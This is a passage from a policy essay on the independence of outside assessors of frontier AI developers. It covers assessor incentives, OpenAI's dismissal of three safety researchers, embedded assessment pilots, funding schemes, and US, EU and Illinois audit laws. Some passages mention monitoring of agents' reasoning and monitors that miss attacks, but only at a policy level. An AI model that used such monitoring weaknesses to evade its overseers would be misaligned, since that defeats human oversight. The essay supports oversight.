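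Each assessor has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a high-risk developer "low". If the three assessors' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. About 98 of the 200 high-risk developers can publish a "low" verdict, along with about 794 of the 800 low-risk ones. The chance that a developer with a published "low" verdict is high-risk is therefore 98 ÷ 892, or 11%, compared with 5.9% when each developer had one assessor. Even though all the assessors are honest, this is about as bad as when pressure from developers turned 30% of "high" findings into "low" ones.

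Few developers could do this today, because there are few assessors. The shortage also gives assessors some bargaining power, because a company that has publicly promised independent evaluation would struggle to explain why METR had refused to work with it.

But there are also few developers. In Dranove and Jin's example, a smog inspector who fails a car loses one customer among hundreds, though a reputation for strictness may drive away more. METR worked with four companies on its joint report, so losing one would have meant losing a quarter of its evidence, and it could not have found an equivalent replacement for Google.

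The supply of assessors is growing. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that he expects an "influx of capital". More assessors would mean more assessments but would also make it easier for a developer to replace a strict assessor.

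### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on people inside the company. An employee finds the right logs, explains what they mean and argues for letting outsiders see more. Tomek Korbak did this job for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, as OpenAI's main technical contact. OpenAI fired him on October 1, 2026, together with two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date.)

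The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* has the fullest account. In September, a technology news site reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and suspected that the three researchers had passed details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face report. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

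The researchers say they never leaked anything confidential and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

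Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal that companies should avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read, but said he had removed company secrets from it first and had permission to discuss it. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

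OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three researchers had published. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the company's statement that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside group. OpenAI told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. In Wang's case, it said it had no problem with the access itself.

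Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the news site. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals but told the Journal that it takes confidentiality seriously.

Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published, because OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was. The researchers can't answer the charge for the same reason. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company may have good legal or ethical reasons for its silence. Someone could also break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to make a company safer.

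The effect on future assessments is much the same whoever is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with OpenAI. But employees who don't know which conversations led to their colleagues losing their jobs have a reason to avoid all such conversations.

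In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders. OpenAI replied that it "strongly" agreed. Mowshowitz observed that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so people should judge it by what it did next.

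### The assessors OpenAI chose

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it didn't. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research published their test of OpenAI's monitoring. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of the company's four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce (an AI research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models as they run).

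OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

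OpenAI now has clearer rules about whom its staff may talk to, at least in Apollo's case, but they don't make it easier to raise a concern in private. OpenAI approves a list of employees for Apollo to speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can ask to add people to the list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming things that assessors hear informally, but someone worried about losing their job is unlikely to use either route. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, so an employee there can talk to METR about other subjects without first getting on a list.

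OpenAI also has a good deal of control over its assessors. In many cases it approves each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine has a conflict of interest too, as it discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some vetting is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a company that can reject individuals without giving a reason can also keep out its critics.

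The length of the pilots also matters. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise. Both organizations will write their reports knowing that OpenAI alone decides who takes part in the next phase. A two-year agreement that neither side could end over an unwelcome finding would give them much more freedom.

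Goodfire fits the description of an independent assessor least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. That counts in its favour, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might one day sell to it.

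Mowshowitz nevertheless calls all four good choices and is glad that OpenAI invited them without being forced to. OpenAI was under pressure, though. California sued it that same week over what the state called a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord. The lawsuit may also make the company more cautious, because a candid report about past failures could help the state's case.

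### Paying from a common fund

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes many safeguards for auditors' independence, including disclosure of their financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR and two at Apollo, so some of them would benefit from a larger market for audits.

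A common fund is the simplest alternative to a direct fee, and Anthropic says it favours one. Developers would pay into the fund, which would pay the assessors, so an assessor who criticised one company would still get paid.

The main objection is that a voluntary fund depends on its largest contributors. If five developers together contribute $100 million a year and one of them provides $40 million, that company can threaten to leave unless the fund drops an assessor the company dislikes. The fund's managers would then face the pressure that the assessor used to face. Fixed contributions over several years would help, as would money from people who don't build AI, but someone would still have to appoint the managers.

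A pooled fund also can't guarantee assessors access. METR already has income that developers don't control, and it still worries about whether they will invite it to do assessments. Pooled funding would do little for nonprofits like METR, since they mostly don't depend on developers for income. It would help firms like Faculty more, but only if they gave up their other business with the developer.

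Insurers might pay instead. Brundage and colleagues want governments to clarify how insurance covers AI risks, and Fortune (2026) carried an argument that independent verification could become a separate field and eventually attract insurers. An insurer that has to pay for a failure wants an accurate assessment, even if it is unflattering. But the insurer's losses are capped by the policy limit. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount from a $1 billion accident as from a catastrophe a thousand times worse, so it has little reason to pay for the extra work of assessing the risk of such a catastrophe.

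### Taking the choice away from the company

If a third party assigned assessors to developers, ideally at random, a developer couldn't reward a lenient assessor with more work. Random assignment would be useful even with only two qualified candidates, because what an assessor wrote this year wouldn't affect its chance of returning next year.

The objection to random assignment is that it wastes the experience assessors gain with a company. METR had spent weeks with Anthropic's internal data when it criticised the company's public account of its research speed. A newcomer would have needed much of that time to learn where the data were. Developers would also have to give access to people they hadn't chosen and might not trust with their secrets, and no one can make them do so while the arrangement is voluntary.

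Random assignment therefore seems better suited to short second opinions than to long placements. METR could stay at Anthropic, for instance, while an organisation drawn by lot spent two weeks each year checking METR's full report against a sample of the evidence. METR would keep its experience but would know that someone Anthropic hadn't chosen might look at its work.

Fathom has proposed that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Freedman warned that without government oversight, assessors who rely on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. A licence would keep out incompetent or dishonest firms. But if developers could still choose among the licensed firms, they would still have a reason to choose the most lenient.

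### Waiting periods and public registers

Waiting periods are meant to stop evaluators from going easy on a future employer, and a developer's former employees from judging their own work. OpenAI includes "cool off periods" in its protocols for embedded assessments. Because the field is so small, these rules can exclude the people who know the most. If an assessor hired Korbak, a strict rule would bar him from any investigation of OpenAI for a year or two, even though few people outside the company know the records of the Hugging Face attack as well as he does. A narrower rule could let former employees explain how a system works but keep them out of the final judgement.

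A waiting period between developers and auditors would also not apply to moves from one outside assessor to another, such as Greenblatt's from Redwood Research to METR.

A public register of conflicts would cost little and could be set up without excluding any assessor. METR already promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. A register could list fees, free credits, shareholdings, joint research, recent employers and every assessment a developer had commissioned, including those it never published. Readers could see, for example, that a company had commissioned three assessments and published only one.

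But readers may not know how to use such a list. They can see that Accenture has other business with Anthropic, but they can't tell whether, or by how much, this made Faculty's report more favourable. They might dismiss a sound report, or trust a biased one too much because it came with a disclosure.

Social ties are even harder to register. In 2025, before either worked at OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on monitoring models' reasoning. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A register that counted co-authorship would link many of the field's best-known researchers to every large developer, but ignoring co-authorship would leave out some of the relationships that matter most. Shared views can also bias an assessment. Many people in these circles believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and assessors who share this belief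 with developers' safety staff may easily overlook the same weak argument.

### Who checks the assessors

Brundage and colleagues also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an assessor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They separately suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of how good the audits are.

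In fields with many inspections, an overseer can find lenient inspectors by comparing their results. Suppose 80% of cars deserve to pass a test. An honest inspector who tests 1,000 typical cars will nearly always pass about 775 to 825, so an inspector who passes 900 needs to explain why. But an AI assessor might complete only ten assessments in several years. If 80% of developers deserve a favourable verdict, an honest assessor will give nine or ten favourable verdicts about 38% of the time, so the overseer can learn almost nothing from the total.

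An overseer of the assessors would have to redo some of their assessments. Developers would have to trust one more group with their confidential evidence, and the overseer would compete with the assessors for staff with the same rare skills. But it might need to redo only one or two assessments a year, as long as neither the assessor nor the developer knew in advance which ones it would choose.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal "safe harbors" to protect people who audit in good faith. These could meet part of the open letter's demand for protection from retaliation, for example by stopping a developer from suing an assessor over an honest finding. They wouldn't help an assessor whose contract ran out. A developer that doesn't renew an agreement after a critical report can say it wanted a fresh perspective, and the assessor would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

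## Government institutes and audits required by law

A developer can let its agreement with a critical assessor lapse, but it can't opt out of an audit required by law. A government could choose an auditor, order a company to open its records to that auditor, and fine the company for refusing. By December 2026, governments had done little of this. The British and American testing institutes still relied on developers' cooperation, and the American state laws in force or about to take effect mostly required companies to describe their own safety work. The EU had gone further by giving the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to examine the most capable models itself.

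### Testing by agreement

UK AISI is part of the British government, but no law requires developers to give it their models. It tests some models before release, with the company's agreement, and others once they are public. Companies may agree because the institute can use national security information that private assessors lack, and because they want good relations with a government that could regulate them.

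The AI Security Institute often has to work quickly. In an early account of its methods, it sorted its tests into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two trying new attacks and studying individual results by hand. The deepest tier, which includes full red teaming and sometimes human uplift studies, can take several weeks. The two to three weeks that outside testers had with GPT-5.5 would barely cover the first two tiers.

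Although UK AISI is a government institute, it did not fully control what it published about Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Anthropic, which developed the model, could review and redact the findings first.

Some of what the institute learns would stay private even if the company were willing to publish it. The institute tries to map how a model could lead to real harm, and says that doing this in detail often requires highly sensitive information about the routes to harm and who might use them. The public is therefore likely to see least of this work, which a government is best placed to do.

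The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and UK AISI had begun joint testing with it under that name. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews. According to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days with a model before release. That would be more time than testers had with GPT-5.5, but companies can still refuse, and the public benefits only if the government acts on its findings or publishes them.

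### Keeping a promise and being safe

Laws on outside assessment differ most in what they require the assessor to judge. Suppose a company promises in its policy to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add filters if the model scores above a certain level. An auditor confirms that the company ran the test, saw a high score and installed the filters, so it passes a compliance audit. A second assessor then attacks the filters and gets a dangerous answer in one of every 20 attempts. The auditor and the assessor can both be right, because the auditor checked whether the company kept its promise, while the assessor checked how much risk remained.

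A compliance audit that only checks companies against their own policies favors those that promise little. A developer that commits to reviewing its agents' logs daily but does so only four days out of five has deviated from its policy, while a competitor that made no commitment has not. An auditor would also find no breach at the four developers that weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, because it would check them against their new policies.

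But compliance audits have the advantage that an auditor can usually answer the question, for example by finding out whether staff ran a test on the promised date. Methods for judging the remaining risk are far less settled. Compliance audits would also catch the simplest kind of failure, in which a company publishes a good policy and then ignores it.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party for a compliance audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the signing, adds that auditors must evaluate whether a company is following its own published safety framework.

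The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. The very largest would also need continuing assessments of whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards were adequate. Only "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Commerce Department could carry out these assessments. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute and lets the assessors' methods change.

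The bill treats a developer's safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If assessors expect a model to bring $50 billion in benefits a year and put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 4%, the expected loss is $40 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. A model with the same risk but only $30 billion in benefits fails. Weighing benefits is reasonable, since few people would ban a useful technology over a tiny risk, but it gives developers a reason to argue for high estimates of their models' benefits.

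### What the rules require

The table covers the rules that require or promise an outside assessment. The FRONTIER Act rows describe the bill as introduced in July.

| Rule | Who faces assessment | Who picks the assessor | What the assessor judges | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The developer | The model's abilities and safeguards | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
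| EU AI Act | Any developer of such a model that the Commission investigates | The Commission | Compliance, or systemic risk | Whatever the Commission publishes |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | Compliance and internal controls | A summary of the audit |
| FRONTIER Act bill: audit | Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years | The developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report |
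| FRONTIER Act bill: assessment | Developers that spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years | The developer, from licensed organisations | Whether safeguards are adequate for the risk | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House Accord | The six signatory companies | The company | Whether controls work as intended | Nothing required |

The FRONTIER Act also sets revenue thresholds, of $50 million for the audit and $5 billion for the assessment, over the same three years.

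The table omits California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act because neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 53 requires major developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, 2025). Campaigners had wanted compulsory audits in both states, but the final version of each law left out that provision (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

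California has since adopted two laws that could help AI developers find competent outside assessors but don't require developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that sets requirements for verification organizations, including their expertise. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time, creating a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

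The White House Accord also leaves the decision to the companies. Each signatory promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is closer to a compliance audit than to a judgement of the remaining risk, because the company decides how its controls are meant to operate. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor. The accord does say that turning its steps into law may make sense later.

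The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for an evaluator and failed to find one. They report to the EU's AI Office and include any outside evaluators' reports they have. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act.

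### What an assessor could demand

For most assessors, the greatest benefit of a law would be the right to see evidence. The European Commission can ask for access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, so a European assessor could examine it without being chosen or paid by the developer.

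The FRONTIER Act would give both kinds of assessor timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. However, a developer could stop compliance auditors from taking notes or copying material, and let them read it only on its premises. An auditor under those rules would find it hard to recheck a figure later, as METR did after leaving OpenAI's offices. By contrast, a developer's restrictions on licensed assessors would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting secrets, and the assessors' reports would have to describe any important limits on what they saw.

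At least once every six months, the licensed assessor would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have no right to approve the report first and could not withdraw after reading an unfavourable draft, whereas METR's four-company pilot allowed companies to withdraw quietly.

The developer would still prepare the public version. It could remove trade secrets, security details and information about its "risk-prevention mechanisms", but only as far as reasonably necessary. It would also have to explain what kind of material it had removed.

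The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms could be broad, because evidence that a monitoring system misses attacks is also information about such a mechanism. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction. An assessor who thought the company had redacted too much would have to persuade one of them to request a review.

### What refusal would cost

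The European Commission can fine a company that refuses it access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market.

Illinois has much smaller penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. If refusing an audit counted as one violation, the invented developer would earn back the $1 million in about 26 minutes and would probably lose more from the bad publicity.

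The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, or up to $365 million per violation over a year. A court could also order the company to comply. Under the White House Accord, a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty.

The FRONTIER Act would also require a licensed assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, including inside the company. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day for disobeying a suspension order. Voluntary assessors such as METR can publish a warning but can't make anyone respond to it.

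None of this is law yet. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring expects in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

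The sponsors are also rewriting the bill. The July text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version under which state laws that are more protective would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text had not appeared by the end of November, so the bill's other terms may change too.

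### Reports the public never sees

Critics of confidential filing can point to the FRONTIER Act, which would exempt assessors' reports to the government from freedom of information requests. If an assessor decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department and the developer, but the bill sets no deadline for telling the public. The next regular report could be six months away, and the developer would have another 30 days to publish it, so people could go on relying on the finding for about seven months after the assessor had withdrawn it.

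Congress could require a one-sentence public notice when an assessor no longer stands by its last report, and leave the rest of the confidentiality rules unchanged. The usual argument for confidentiality is that a regulator can use evidence that would be dangerous to publish. That is true of instructions for making a weapon, but this notice would reveal very little.

Requiring assessments by law would still make a missing report easier to interpret. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would publish a list of registered large developers, all of which would have to publish yearly audits. Readers could check the list against the published audits to see which companies had not published one, even if every report were heavily redacted.

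### Governments have interests too

A government may want its country's AI companies to outcompete foreign ones. In September 2025, the US Center published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, behind American models in performance and security. The findings may well be right, but the US government openly wanted the American companies to succeed. Governments also buy AI systems, including for defence, and may not want to publicise a supplier's weaknesses.

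The FRONTIER Act would concentrate a good deal of power in the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses assessors and would make the final decision on emergency orders. A secretary who wanted faster progress could ignore an assessor's warning, and one who disliked a particular company could use a weak warning against it.

The bill has some protections against both. An emergency order would need a written basis and would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding, and the company could challenge it in court. State attorneys general could choose to receive assessors' reports and could sue a developer if the federal government didn't. Having several governments examine the same companies would be a further check, because the British, EU and US authorities are unlikely to all want to suppress the same findings.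 All of them would still depend on the companies for honest records.

Public authority also protects assessors more from the developer than from the state. A licensed assessor would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had examined. But it would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That should make assessors more willing to criticise. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect their licences, which would make the important ones harder for readers to find.

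### Finding enough auditors

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, has argued that no credible system of independent AI auditing exists yet. The group opposes much state regulation of AI, but it has a point. If unqualified firms did the audits, the public would get official-looking reports that meant very little.

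METR's November assessment of Anthropic provides a rough basis for estimating how many assessors the FRONTIER Act would require. It took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. If the Act covered five very large developers, each needing two reports a year, ten reports of that size would take about six people working full time. But METR was studying one question, while a licensed assessor would have to cover governance, monitoring and several kinds of catastrophic risk. If each report took five times as much work, the country would need about 30 specialists. That is more than half of METR's entire staff, though an industry of this size could plausibly supply them.

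Lawmakers have tried to allow for the shortage. Illinois won't require developers to have an audit until 2028, which MultiState thinks gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. The FRONTIER Act would let assessors subcontract specialised work, and its assessment requirement would begin a year after the government licensed the first organisation able to accept a client. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and the department took its full 180 days to write the rules, the first compulsory assessments might not begin until 2029. That is a long wait given how quickly METR's March 2026 findings about agents were expected to go out of date.

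Supporters reply that legal demand will produce the supply of auditors. One endorsement of the bill, which Capitol Releases reproduces, calls federal third-party evaluation a good way to build capacity quickly and to see how companies use AI internally. Few people will train for a job that depends on occasional invitations from a handful of developers, and yearly audits required by law would offer them a more reliable career. Compliance audits could start first, since they need fewer people who can attack a model or judge its reasoning. Lawmakers might then treat these easier audits as enough and never require anyone to assess the risk itself.
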